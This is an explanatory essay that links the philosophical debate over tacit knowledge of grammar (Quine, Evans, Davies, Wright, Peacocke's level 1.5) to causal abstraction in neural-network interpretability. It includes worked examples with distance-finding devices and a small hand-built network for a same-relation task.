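# Causal abstraction and Peacocke's level 1.5: when does a network draw on the information in a grammar?

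## What is the difference between fitting a grammar and being guided by it?

Causal abstraction tests whether a neural network has the same causal structure as a simpler model, such as the grammar of a language. Researchers change states inside the network and check whether its output changes as the simpler model predicts. A level 1.5 explanation, a term from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, states the information that a mechanism draws on but leaves open which algorithm it runs. A network that passes the causal test for a grammar may draw on the information in that grammar, or the grammar may only be a correct description of how the network works. Philosophers and linguists have had much the same dispute about people since the 1960s, and most of the distinctions needed for the dispute about networks come from that earlier one.

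### What speakers know and cannot state

In linguistics, a grammar is a theory of a language, not advice on how to speak it. In *What Every Speaker Knows* (1971), the philosopher Stephen Stich describes how grammarians work. Their data are mostly speakers' judgments about expressions: that a string of words is or isn't a sentence, that a sentence has two meanings, or that two sentences are the active and passive versions of each other. The grammarian writes rules and definitions that together entail those judgments. One rule might be that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, but it takes a definition of "subject" to entail that "Mary" is the subject of "Mary had a little lamb". As with the theory of ideal gases, the grammarian ignores some mismatches with the data in order to get a theory at all. Because rules can apply to their own results (a sentence can contain another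 sentence), a short list of them can cover an unlimited number of sentences.

Noam Chomsky, who did most to establish this kind of theory, also claimed that speakers know the grammar of their language. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he called a speaker's competence "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and took grammar to be the study of that competence. If this is knowledge, it is an odd kind, because speakers often cannot state what they know. *Knowledge and Semantic Competence* (Johnson and Lepore 2004) gives an example. English speakers accept "John doubted that any senators were drunk" and reject "John believed that any senators were drunk", yet most of them could not state the principle that separates the two. Chomsky's answer was that they know it tacitly, meaning that they have it and use it but cannot bring it to mind.

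One of Chomsky's examples is the sentence "I had a book stolen", which can mean that somebody stole a book from me, that I got somebody to steal one, or that I had almost succeeded in stealing one myself. Many people see only one of these readings until a linguist paraphrases the others, and then they agree at once. Chomsky took this to show that the linguist had taught them nothing new about English and had only made an existing intuition visible. It is hard to tell how much he meant by this. Stich looked for passages in which Chomsky states outright that speakers know the rules of their grammar, as opposed to facts about particular sentences, but mostly found him saying that speakers have "mastered" or "internalized" the rules. Stich himself denied that speakers know either the rules or the facts.

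The usual argument for tacit knowledge, as Johnson and Lepore present it, is that it explains linguistic behaviour better than any rival account. An obvious rival is that a grammar might correctly describe a speaker's behaviour without the speaker having to know the grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares the speaker to a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations correctly describes her movements, but nobody supposes that she has to know the equations to stay upright.

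### Quine's schoolboys

W. V. Quine gave this question its classic form in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagines that boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar on the Latin model, while boys at another learn it from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars pick out exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, since a grammar fits behaviour if it describes it truly. Each grammar guides only half of them, because guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and for Quine it also requires that the person know the rule and be able to state it. Native speakers of English fit both grammars and are guided by neither. Falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies in the same sense. Behaviour conforms to a rule if it matches the rule,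 whatever produces it. Tacit knowledge would have to be a state that carries the rule and causally explains the behaviour, though the person need not be able to state the rule. Quine called this the "Chomskian midpoint", and he doubted that anyone had said clearly what it was.

The doubt is serious because different grammars can easily have the same output. Take a tiny language with two determiners ("the", "a"), three nouns and two verbs, whose sentences all look like "the dog barked". One grammar first joins the determiner to the noun and then adds the verb. Another first joins the noun to the verb and then puts the determiner in front. Both yield the same twelve sentences, so no judgment about which strings are sentences could favour one grammar over the other. If a speaker nonetheless has one of them tacitly in mind, there must be a fact about how the speaker groups the words, and we should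 be able to say what would count as evidence for it. Asking the speaker doesn't help because, as Quine points out, "are 'the' and 'dog' really a unit?" is the question the grammarian needs a test for, and an informant's answer gives no clue to what the question means. (His example is a string ABC, which one grammar divides as AB and C, and another as A and BC.) Nor can a linguist hope to rule out every grammar but one, since, as Johnson and Lepore note in setting out his argument, a theory with one finite set of axioms has infinitely many.

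Quine did not claim that the midpoint was empty. He accepted dispositions, and he allowed that speakers who agreed about every sentence might still differ in which transformations or inferences they were prepared to make. But he asked for a criterion. Johnson and Lepore find two demands in his text. The first is to explain how there could be evidence for one grammar over another with the same output. The second is to show that there is such evidence for actual speakers, which they think is closer to Quine's spirit and harder to do. The best-known reply does well on the first demand.

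### Evans's hundred sentences

The British philosopher Gareth Evans replied in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), which is about meaning rather than syntax. The semantic theories he considered have axioms about words and theorems that state the condition under which each sentence is true. They raise the same problem as Quine's, because different axioms can yield the same theorems. Evans used a version of the problem small enough to examine completely. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the case in detail and adds several objections to it.

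The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). The only way to make a sentence is to couple a name with a predicate, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 sentences. Philosophers call the simplest theory of it T1. It is a list with one axiom for each sentence. One axiom states that "Fa" is true just when John is bald, another that "Ga" is true just when he is happy, and the other 98 have the same form. The rival theory, T2, has an axiom for each word and one for putting words together:

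- ten axioms for names, such as: "a" denotes John;
- ten axioms for predicates, such as: an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald;
- one combining axiom: coupling a name with a predicate yields a true sentence just when the thing that the name denotes satisfies the predicate.

T2 has 21 axioms, and deriving the meaning of "Fa" takes three of them. By the combining axiom, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" denotes satisfies "F". That object is John, and John satisfies "F" if and only if he is bald. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, which is an axiom in T1 but a theorem in T2. The same goes for the other 99 sentences, so a speaker who understands the whole language fits T1 and T2 equally well.

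Evans proposed treating tacit knowledge of an axiom as a disposition. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if and only if the speaker has the following disposition. For any predicate Φ and property P, if the speaker tacitly knows that an object satisfies Φ just when it is P, and hears Φ coupled with "a", the speaker will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John is P. The definition for predicates has the same form, with the roles of name and predicate swapped.

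This does not yet distinguish between speakers, because a person who had memorised the hundred sentences one by one would also make the right judgment whenever "a" turned up. Evans therefore read "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, in which ascribing a disposition means ascribing an underlying state that causes the pattern of behaviour. On this reading, T1 and T2 make different claims about what is inside the speaker. T1 requires 100 separate states, each responsible for one sentence. T2 requires 20 states, one for each word. The causal explanation of the speaker's reaction to any sentence must involve two of them, and each state must help cause the reactions to the ten sentences that contain its word.

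We can test these claims without examining anyone's brain, and Evans named the evidence he would look for. The first kind is how speakers learn. A speaker with T2's structure who has met "a" in some sentences and "G" in others should understand "Ga" on first hearing. In the best case, ten sentences that together use every word once would be enough for the speaker to understand the other ninety, provided the speaker can tell which part of each meaning belongs to which word. A speaker with T1's structure would have to learn all hundred. The second kind is how speakers lose understanding through forgetting, disease or injury. If a speaker with T2's structure stops understanding "Fa", the state for "a" or the state for "F" has failed, and the speaker should lose other sentences too, ten in all if one state has failed and nineteen if both have. A speaker with T1's structure could lose "Fa" and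 keep the rest. Johnson and Lepore list a third kind, which is how speakers perceive the structure of sentences they hear. Evans thought a full neurophysiological account of understanding would settle the matter. Wright thinks this gets the order wrong, because we would use the patterns of learning and loss to decide which neurophysiological account to believe.

Martin Davies, another Oxford philosopher, took up the example in 1987 and added a further test, revision. As the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), on In the Space of Reasons, explains, Davies used it to distinguish T2 from a third theory, T3, which has no combining axiom. Instead, each of T3's ten predicate axioms also covers combination, so the axiom for "F" gives the truth condition of any name coupled with "F". T3 has 20 axioms, one fewer than T2, which presumably explains Davies's subtitle, "Can a 5%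 Difference Matter?" Suppose speakers had to change what it means to couple a name with a predicate, so that the sentence now denied the predicate of the object. A speaker with T2's structure would have one thing to revise, and all 100 sentences would change together. With T3's structure there would be ten things to revise, so a speaker might change four predicates and leave the other six unchanged.

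### Davies's common factor

Davies also saw that Evans's idea does not depend on names, predicates or even language. It applies to any system that turns inputs into outputs, where some of the transitions fall under a pattern. In Evans's language, for example, the ten transitions from a sentence containing "a" to a judgment about John fall under one pattern. The system conforms to the corresponding rule if the pattern holds. For the system to know the rule tacitly, Davies also required that one component, a causal common factor, mediate all the transitions that fall under the pattern. When the system tacitly knows a whole theory, its causal structure should mirror the structure of the theory's derivations. If the proofs of several theorems use the same axiom, the causal explanations of the corresponding outputs should run through the same state.

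This gives the midpoint a definite sense without requiring the speaker to state anything. Two systems can agree on every input and still differ in whether they have a common factor for "a". Taken literally, though, the condition is weak, because every sentence passes through the ear, which would then count as a common factor. Davies did not think a shared cause was enough, and he wanted the causal structure to be sensitive to the information stored in it.

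Wright doubts that even a well-placed common factor would favour T2. He grants that data about learning and loss would be highly significant. But even if all the data came out as Evans hoped, a theorist could keep T1, the plain list, and add a few hypotheses about causes, for example that a single neurophysiological state plays a part in the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a". This would describe the speaker's dispositions and their causal structure as well as T2 does, without mentioning denotation. So why suppose that the state has the content "a denotes John", when all the evidence concerns which capacities are acquired and lost together? *In the Space of Reasons* reports an answer from the philosopher Alexander Miller: if a theory is constrained to yield the right meanings, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. That answers a worry about the theory's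 subject matter, but it seems to do less for a worry about the state, because a theorist can choose T2 for its convenience in deriving meanings and still have no reason to credit the speaker with its axioms.

Wright connects this to the fact that T2 has 21 axioms while Evans asks for only 20 states. No state corresponds to the combining axiom, because a speaker who has all the dispositions for names and predicates is already disposed to understand every combination of the two. Yet without that axiom T2 would yield no theorems. Wright argues that if the axioms only described dispositions, this one should have been redundant, so Evans cannot have given a satisfactory reading of what the axioms contain. Wright also has a lesser complaint, that Evans defines knowledge of names in terms of knowledge of predicates and vice versa, though Wright concedes that this partly reflects what it is to understand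 a word.

Wright's own suggestion was to think of a theory of meaning as we think of a program. Homing pigeons find their way back from places they have never seen. An engineer could work out, without experiments, what a device would have to compute from the features a pigeon can sense to do the same. Biologists could then investigate whether pigeons embody that device. We would not need to say that pigeons believe the program. Nor would each item of information in it need a separate state with a separate disposition, as it does in Evans's account. Wright acknowledged that he had not explained what it is for a system to "embody" information. Peacocke's level 1.5 is one attempt to explain this.

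### What changes with a neural network

Evans's proposal also had a practical problem. Wright observed that philosophers who wrote theories of meaning for fragments of English had mostly used no data about how people acquire or lose words. They relied on intuitions about what sentences mean, which fit T1 and T2 equally well. Data about loss are hard to get, because nobody can remove one word's state from a speaker's head to see which sentences the speaker stops understanding, and real injuries seldom remove just one such state. So Evans had shown how there could be evidence for one theory over another, but Quine's harder demand, for the evidence itself, remained largely unmet.

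A neural network is a far easier thing to open. It takes an input in the form of a list of numbers (in a language model, the numbers stand for words or pieces of words) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. In the simplest design the rule is

$h_{k+1} = f(W_k h_k + b_k)$

where $h_k$ is the list of activations at layer $k$, $W_k$ is a table of numbers called weights, which fix how strongly each activation affects each one in the next layer, $b_k$ is a list of constants, and $f$ is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives the output, which in a language model is a probability for each possible next word. Large language models use more elaborate layers, but they too turn one list of numbers into the next by means of weights. Nobody writes the weights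 by hand. A training procedure starts from random values and adjusts them, a little at a time, so as to make the outputs on a large stock of examples more accurate.

All these numbers are in a computer's memory, so a researcher can stop the computation halfway, copy the activations, set some of them to zero or replace them with others, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The researcher can also rerun the same input with everything else unchanged, and undo the damage by reloading the original values. Evans had to hope for a suggestive pattern of forgetting, but a researcher can remove a single state and count the sentences the network then gets wrong.

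This puts networks at Quine's midpoint. Unlike the Danish schoolboys, a language model learns English from text and not from a grammar book, so whether it can recite a rule tells us little about how it makes its sentences. If its sentences are good English, it fits every grammar that generates them. It is an open question whether anything inside the model functions as a rule that belongs to one of those grammars and not to the others, but experiments now bear on it.

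Finding T2's states in a network is harder than Evans's example suggests. Consider a small network that takes a name and a predicate from his language and gives the right truth condition for all 100 sentences. T1, T2 and T3 all fit it. To look for T2's state for "a", a researcher has to decide which activations make it up. The state might be one number, or a pattern across a whole layer whose units are also used for the other nineteen words. Suppose the researcher finds that replacing one pattern with the corresponding pattern for "b" turns all ten judgments about John into judgments about Harry. That is better evidence than Evans had for a human speaker. But Wright's question still applies, because a defender of T1 can accept the result and take it to show how the network stores its list.

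## What did Peacocke mean by level 1.5?

Wright suggested that a pigeon, or a speaker, might embody information without believing it and without keeping each item in a separate state, but he did not explain what embodying it would involve. Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology: Language, Perception and Level 1.5*, approached nearly the same problem from psychology. He started from the neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982), which distinguishes three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information, and added level 1.5 between the first and the second. Later in 1986, the same journal printed commentaries by James Higginbotham and Stephen Schiffer under the shared title *Peacocke on Explanation in Psychology* (1986), and Peacocke replied to his commentators.

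### Marr's three levels

Marr thought of vision as an information-processing task, and he wanted psychologists to work out what the task was before asking how the brain performs it. He called this first level of explanation computational. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, point out that it has two parts, what is computed and why. Marr's own example was a cash register, which adds up prices. It adds rather than multiplies because addition meets all the conditions we expect a bill to meet, and multiplication doesn't meet them all. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and one who returns an item should get its price back. The total should stay the same if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two lots.

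At the algorithmic level, the theorist describes how the register represents numbers and what steps take it from the prices to the total. It might use decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying the tens, or it might use binary. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out these steps, such as toothed wheels in an old till and transistors in a new one. The choice of algorithm often depends on the parts available. For example, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, has a fast step-by-step algorithm that suits digital computers and a parallel one that suits laser optics. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis and not of organisation, so the computational level describes the same register as the other two, not a larger part of the machine.

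Marr placed Chomsky's grammar at the computational level. He thought critics who looked for its rules in the moment-by-moment processing of sentences had mistaken it for an algorithm. This protects the grammar from a bad objection but leaves it open to Quine's objection. If a computational theory only describes which function a speaker computes, then two grammars that yield the same sentences are the same theory, and we cannot ask which of them the speaker has.

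### Why a grammar fits neither level

One grammar for the language with two determiners, three nouns and two verbs first joins the determiner to the noun. Two quite different programs could use this grammar to check whether a string is a sentence. One works upwards from the words. It reads "the" and "dog", combines them into a noun phrase, reads "barked", and combines the noun phrase with the verb to make a sentence. The other works downwards. It starts with the goal of finding a sentence, which the grammar breaks into a noun phrase and then a verb. It next breaks the noun phrase into a determiner and then a noun, and only then checks the words. We can also write an upward and a downward program for the rival grammar, which first joins the noun to the verb.

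The four programs are the same at the computational level, since each accepts the same twelve strings and rejects all others, but they all differ at the algorithmic level. Two of them use the information that a determiner and a noun form a unit, and the other two use the information that a noun and a verb do. A linguist choosing between the grammars cares about this grouping, which is too fine for Marr's computational level and too coarse for his algorithmic one. An explanation at level 1.5 captures the grouping because it identifies the information the algorithm draws on and leaves the order of the steps open.

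Real parsing programs vary in the same way. Pereplyotchik's *Psychosyntax* (2017), a book about the place of grammar in the mind, describes top-down procedures, bottom-up procedures, and left-corner procedures, which mix the other two. All three can work from the same simple grammar. Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* describes competence models in general in much the same terms. Such models specify far more than the function to be computed, but they are more abstract than any particular algorithm, and they are valuable because they pick out a class of algorithms with something in common.

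The idea that a grammar isn't an algorithm also has some history. In the 1960s psychologists tested the derivational theory of complexity, which Pereplyotchik also discusses. Grammars of the time derived some sentences from others by transformations, so the theory predicted that a sentence would be harder to process the more transformations its derivation contained. Early results on passive and negative sentences seemed to support this. But listeners had no more trouble with "John phoned the girl up" than with "John phoned up the girl", although the grammars derived the first from the second by an extra step. This counts against a grammar if it describes the steps a listener goes through, but much less if it describes only the information those steps use, because a listener could use that information in many orders.

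Some disputes about grammar don't need level 1.5. If the listener's task is to work out how the words of a sentence group together, and not merely to accept or reject it, then the rival grammars compute different functions, because they group "the dog barked" differently. Marr's computational level can then distinguish them. But two grammars can also group every sentence the same way and still differ in the information they use. For example, we could replace the general rule for noun phrases with a list of the six that the language allows ("the dog", "a dog" and so on). Every sentence would keep its grouping, but a listener who used the list would rely on six particular facts instead of one general one. This is a small version of the difference between T1 and T2.

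### Three ways to find a distance

The point is not special to language. Suppose a device has to find how far away an object is, given the object's physical size P and the angle R that it takes up in the field of view. For small angles, measured in radians, the distance is very nearly P/R. A person 1.8 metres tall who takes up 0.09 radians, or about five degrees, is 1.8/0.09 = 20 metres away. Here are three devices that give this answer:

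- The divider takes 1.8 and 0.09 and divides one by the other.
- The subtractor finds the logarithms of the two numbers, which are about 0.255 and −1.046 in base 10. It subtracts the second from the first to get 1.301, and converts back: 10 to the power 1.301 is 20. A slide rule works like this, with lengths in place of written numbers.
- The table has a row for each size from 0.1 to 3 metres in steps of 0.1, and a column for each angle from 0.01 to 0.5 radians in steps of 0.01. It finds the row for 1.8 and the column for 0.09, and reads off the 20 stored there. It has 30 × 50 = 1,500 entries.

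The three devices compute the same function if we use only the sizes and angles in the table and ignore rounding. They also share Marr's "why", since each device's answer is appropriate because of how size, angle and distance are related in the world. So even a full account at the computational level doesn't distinguish them. All three differ at the algorithmic level. To apply level 1.5, we ask which of them draw on the information that distance is P/R.

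The divider draws on the formula, if anything does, but the table doesn't. The table draws on 1,500 separate facts, one of which is that an object 1.8 metres tall taking up 0.09 radians is 20 metres away. Somebody probably used the formula to calculate the entries, but the table would work in the same way if a surveyor had filled it in with a tape measure. The formula explains why the entries are correct, but level 1.5 concerns how the device gets from its inputs to its answers, and the table doesn't use the formula to do that.

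The subtractor is a harder case. It never divides, and we might say it uses the information that log distance equals log size minus log angle. For positive numbers, this is true exactly when distance is P/R, so it is unclear whether the subtractor uses the same information as the divider in another notation, or different information. If every difference in formulation counts, each algorithm will have its own information, and level 1.5 will be no different from the algorithmic level. If instead two statements carry the same information whenever neither could be true without the other, then a table with an entry for every possible size and angle would carry, across all its entries, exactly what the formula does, and we could no longer say that the table and the divider draw on different information. Level 1.5 therefore needs a standard for when two statements carry the same information that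 is looser than the first and stricter than the second, and it isn't obvious that there is a principled one.

In this case, at least, there is a sensible answer. The subtractor draws on the information that distance is P/R, and on a fact about logarithms that lets it use this information without dividing. The fact about logarithms is pure arithmetic and would be just as useful for calculating a price per kilo. The subtractor and the divider both draw on the information about distance, so for anyone interested in distances, they belong together at level 1.5, and the table does not belong with them.

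The subtractor could also get its logarithms from a table, so the difference is not between looking things up and calculating. It would need 30 entries for the sizes and 50 for the angles, or 80 in place of 1,500, plus one operation to combine them. Each of those entries would contribute to many answers, while each entry in the big table contributes to only one. The subtractor's tables would have the structure of Evans's T2, and the big table has that of T1.

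The distance formula also shows that "information" here doesn't have to be true. P/R is an approximation that gets worse as the angle grows. An object 1.8 metres tall that takes up one radian when seen head-on is about 1.65 metres away, but the divider will put it at 1.8. If an animal overestimated the distance of large, close objects by just these amounts, we would have some reason to think that it was using P/R and not the exact formula. (Only some, because a table that somebody had filled in by dividing would make the same mistakes.)

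### The criterion for grammars

Peacocke returned to language in "When Is a Grammar Psychologically Real?" (1989), where he proposed, roughly, that a grammar's rule is psychologically real for a speaker when the mechanism behind the speaker's understanding draws on the information that the rule expresses. For "the dog barked", the question is whether a listener's mechanism uses the information that "the" and "dog" form a unit. The listener doesn't have to be able to report this information. The criterion requires more than a correct description of the listener's behaviour, but it doesn't require a particular algorithm, so the mechanism may work from the words up or from the sentence down.

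For a mechanism to draw on information, the information must at least help explain how the mechanism produces its results, not just be true of them. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* contrasts a falling stone, which merely conforms to a law, with a cook who explicitly appeals to a memorised recipe. The paper places the interesting cases, including the eye, between these two. In Marr's theory, an early step in vision is to find edges, and a computer can do this by applying formulae from calculus to the pattern of brightness in an image. Cells in the retina get nearly the same result by comparing the light at one spot with the light around it. If we treat the retina as we treated the subtractor, it may well draw on the information that edges lie where brightness changes sharply. It does not need the theorems of calculus, just as the divider does not need the ones about logarithms.

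A level 1.5 explanation also requires the mechanism to have states that stand for something. Suppose the divider's circuit turns 1.8 and 0.09 into 20. The same circuit could be used to calculate journey times, since someone who walks 0.09 kilometres a minute needs 20 minutes to cover 1.8 kilometres. The arithmetic alone doesn't make the circuit concern distances rather than journey times. To say that it draws on information about distance, we have to take its input states to stand for sizes and angles and its output state to stand for a distance, presumably because of what they are connected to outside the circuit. But the rule doesn't need a state of its own. No part of the divider has to have the content "distance is P/R", in the way that one of its states has the content "1.8 metres", because the rule can lie in how the device gets from some contentful states to others.

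This helps with Wright's puzzle about T2's combining axiom, which had no state of its own on Evans's account. Peacocke's criterion depends on what information the mechanism draws on, not on whether each item has its own state, so the combining axiom can count as real for a speaker whose mechanism uses it. In the version of the subtractor with two small tables, the axiom's counterpart is the rule that you find a distance by subtracting one entry from the other, and the device relies on that rule.

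Davies's causal common factor is more specific than "draws on", a relation that still needs explaining, because we could in principle find a component through which all the relevant transitions pass. Such a component is easy to identify in the divider and the subtractor. The table has one too, because a single reading mechanism fetches every answer. Davies's demand for sensitivity to the stored information is meant to rule out such cases, and Peacocke's notion of information helps to explain that demand. The shared component must do something that depends on how size, angle and distance are related. The reading mechanism doesn't, since it would work the same way on a table of train fares. The divider would also work the same way on other quantities, as the walker showed, so the difference has to be that its operation, applied to sizes and angles, is the one that their relation to distance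 requires. The reading mechanism would work for any relation, as long as someone had filled in the entries to match.

This doesn't answer Wright's other question to Evans, which is why a speaker's state should have the content "a denotes John" at all. Peacocke can answer that the content belongs in the explanation because we want to explain how the speaker gets the meaning of a sentence right, and a description of the causal structure alone leaves out meaning. Wright could reply that this shows only that the theorist needs the content.

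### Does the rule have to be written down?

Suppose we build a fourth device, a programmable calculator with the line "D = P/R" stored in its memory. Whenever it receives a size and an angle, it reads the line and follows it. Unlike the divider, this device has an inner sentence that expresses the rule. If drawing on information required an inner sentence, the divider would not draw on the information, and neither would any speaker whose grammar was built into how the brain works rather than stored as text.

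That requirement would be too strong. The calculator needs some way to get from the line "D = P/R" to dividing. If this also had to be a stored sentence, the calculator would need another rule to apply that sentence, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll made a similar point about logic in 1895, in a dialogue where a tortoise keeps asking for one more premise before he will accept a conclusion. At some point a system has to follow a rule without consulting a statement of it. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the hypothesis that thought takes place in an inner language, accepted this. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he held that the data a mind works on must be explicit, in structured symbols, but that the program that works on them need not be explicit.

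Davies argued in 1991 that for one component to mediate all the transitions that fall under a rule, the states that feed into it must share some physical property that it responds to. In Evans's terms, the states for "Fa" and "Ga" would need something in common that engages the state for "a". This is already a modest kind of syntax. Víctor Verdejo later went further in *The Commitment to LOT* (LOT stands for "language of thought"), arguing that anyone who accepts realist explanations in terms of contentful states is committed to an inner language. How much this commits them to depends on what counts as a language. The subtractor's two lengths have parts that correspond to size and angle, and the device combines them systematically, but few people would call them a sentence.

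Jonathan Knowles had a different disagreement with Peacocke and Davies, about whether the speaker, and not just some mechanism inside the speaker, stands in a relation to the grammar. In a 2000 paper he argued that knowledge of grammatical principles is a propositional attitude, like belief. Rattan (2002), in *Tacit knowledge of grammar*, calls this view cognitivism and defends Peacocke and Davies's non-cognitivist account against it. He argues that Knowles has given no reason to think that Chomskyan linguistics needs cognitivism, and that cognitivism faces philosophical problems anyway.

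The trouble is that rules of grammar don't seem to meet our normal expectations of beliefs. Stich pointed out that beliefs combine with each other. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at five, and learns that it is now six, will conclude that it is shut. Evans compared a person who believes that something is poisonous with a rat that merely avoids it. The rat's state only leads to avoidance, while the person may also warn a friend or poison an enemy. Evans also held that someone who can think that Paris is large and that Rome is old must be able to think that Paris is old. He called this the Generality Constraint. Pereplyotchik contrasts what most New Yorkers know about pizza in Brooklyn with the principle that only the features on functional heads are subject to parametric variation, which no one uses in everyday reasoning. Rattan adds a constraint about self-knowledge and argues that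 all of these requirements come from rationality. If he is right, explanations that appeal to a speaker's grammar are of a different kind from those that appeal to beliefs.

Barrios reaches a similar conclusion in *Knowledge of Grammar and Concept Possession* by considering which concepts speakers have. To believe the principles of their grammar, speakers would need the concepts in them, including technical ones from syntactic theory. Most speakers lack those technical concepts, so they don't believe or know much of what their grammars contain, and we can attribute those contents only to processes below the level of the person. A cognitivist could reply that speakers possess the concepts tacitly too. But a tacit concept that the speaker can't use in any other thought looks a lot like a state that a mechanism draws on, and the remaining disagreement with Peacocke would be mostly about whether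 to call that state a belief.

Pereplyotchik himself distinguishes the rules of a grammar from the structures they assign to sentences. He argues that listeners form inner representations of phrase structure. His evidence includes garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where readers seem to commit to one structure and then have to abandon it, and structural priming, the tendency to reuse a construction one has just met. He treats the grammar itself as a set of procedural dispositions that the language system embodies. On this view, a listener has a state that represents "the dog" as a noun phrase but need not have one that represents the rule for noun phrases, just as the divider has states for a size and a distance but none for the formula that connects them.

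## What does a causal abstraction show about a network?

The theory of causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to share its causal structure with a simpler model. Whether a network does so is a different question from Peacocke's. Scientists have applied the theory to weather patterns, epidemics and batteries, where a few large-scale variables can stand in for many small ones. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose the theory as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by finding simple algorithms in them.

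### Running a model and interfering with it

In a causal model, each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism that sets its value from the values of other variables. Take a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983, which psychologists use to test abstract thought. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "yes" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. For pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the answer is "no" because only the first pair matches.

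The obvious method is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and see whether the two results agree. As a causal model, this has four input variables $X_1$ to $X_4$ for the shapes, two intermediate variables and an output:

$$Y_1 = [X_1 = X_2], \qquad Y_2 = [X_3 = X_4], \qquad Z = [Y_1 = Y_2]$$

The square brackets give "true" if the equation inside them holds and "false" if it doesn't. To run the model, we fill in the shapes and work forwards. For the input above, $Y_1$ is true, $Y_2$ is false and $Z$ is false.

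An intervention fixes the value of a variable and overrides its mechanism. If we set $Y_2$ to true and leave everything else alone, $Z$ becomes true, although the triangle and the square still don't match. A neural network is a causal model too, with its activations as the variables and the steps between layers as the mechanisms.

### When one model abstracts another

Let $L$ be the network (the low-level model) and $H$ the simple model (the high-level one). Write $\mathrm{Solve}(L)$ for the values of all the network's variables after a run, and $L_i$ for the network under an intervention $i$. To compare the two models we need a function $\tau$, which turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of $H$, and a function $\omega$, which turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on $H$. The high-level model abstracts the network under these two functions if, for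 every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model with it. Causal abstraction requires both routes to give the same result. Giving a model an input is also an intervention, because it sets the input variables, so the condition covers ordinary behaviour too.

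What a causal abstraction shows about a network depends on where $\tau$ and $\omega$ come from. In a constructive abstraction, we sort the network's variables into groups, one for each high-level variable and one for the variables we ignore. Each group that stands for a high-level variable has an alignment map, a function from the group's states to the values of that variable. The groups and maps together determine $\tau$ and $\omega$.

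Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment of this kind amounts to three operations: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging the values of a group. An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows why we would want to merge values. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson. It would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so the difference-making value is "red".

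If a high-level model has no intermediate variables, the condition for causal abstraction requires only that the network give the right output for each input. Conformity to a rule is therefore the simplest case of causal abstraction. T1, the plain list of truth conditions for Evans's hundred sentences, has no intermediate variables, so any network that gives all hundred truth conditions correctly has T1 as an abstraction, whatever goes on inside it. T2 has an intermediate variable for the object that the name denotes. A researcher who specifies which activations stand for that object can use T2, but not T1, to predict what will happen when those activations change.

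### The "same relation" network in numbers

Researchers also have to decide which states to put into the network. Arbitrary numbers might produce a state that the network never reaches by itself, and we could then learn little from its output about how it normally works. The standard solution is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of one group. She then runs the network on another input, the base, but replaces that group's activations with the recorded ones and lets the later layers continue as usual. She makes the matching change in the high-level model, for example by giving $Y_2$ its value from the source while running the rest of the model on the base.

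Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to show how this works. It represents each shape by two randomly chosen numbers:

- pentagon: 0.012 and −0.301
- square: −0.812 and 0.456
- triangle: 0.682 and 0.333

Call the four shapes in the input $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the two numbers of $a$. The first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) has eight neurons, the units that each hold one activation. All its weights are 1, −1 or 0. Neurons 1 to 4 compare the first two shapes:

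$$\max(a_1-b_1,0),\quad \max(a_2-b_2,0),\quad \max(b_1-a_1,0),\quad \max(b_2-a_2,0)$$

Neurons 5 to 8 do the same for $c$ and $d$. If $a$ and $b$ match, neurons 1 to 4 are all zero. If they don't, the sum of the four, which we can call $u$, is a measure of how far apart the shapes are. Let $v$ be the corresponding sum for neurons 5 to 8. The second hidden layer also has eight neurons, but four of them are always zero. The other four hold $\max(u-v,0)$, $\max(v-u,0)$, $v$ and $u$, and the output adds these up with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

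$$O = |u - v| - 0.99\,(u + v)$$

In the article, the last two weights need only be slightly closer to zero than −1. The figure of 0.99 comes from a simplified version of the network in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

We read the answer as "yes" if $O$ is zero or less, and as "no" if it is positive. If both pairs match, $u$, $v$ and $O$ are all 0. If only one pair matches, either $u$ or $v$ is 0, and $O$ is positive because it is one per cent of the other. If neither pair matches, $u$ and $v$ are of similar size, so their difference is much less than their sum and $O$ is well below zero. The minus signs are essential because with weights of +0.99, $O$ would be positive whenever neither pair matched, and the network would get all those cases wrong.

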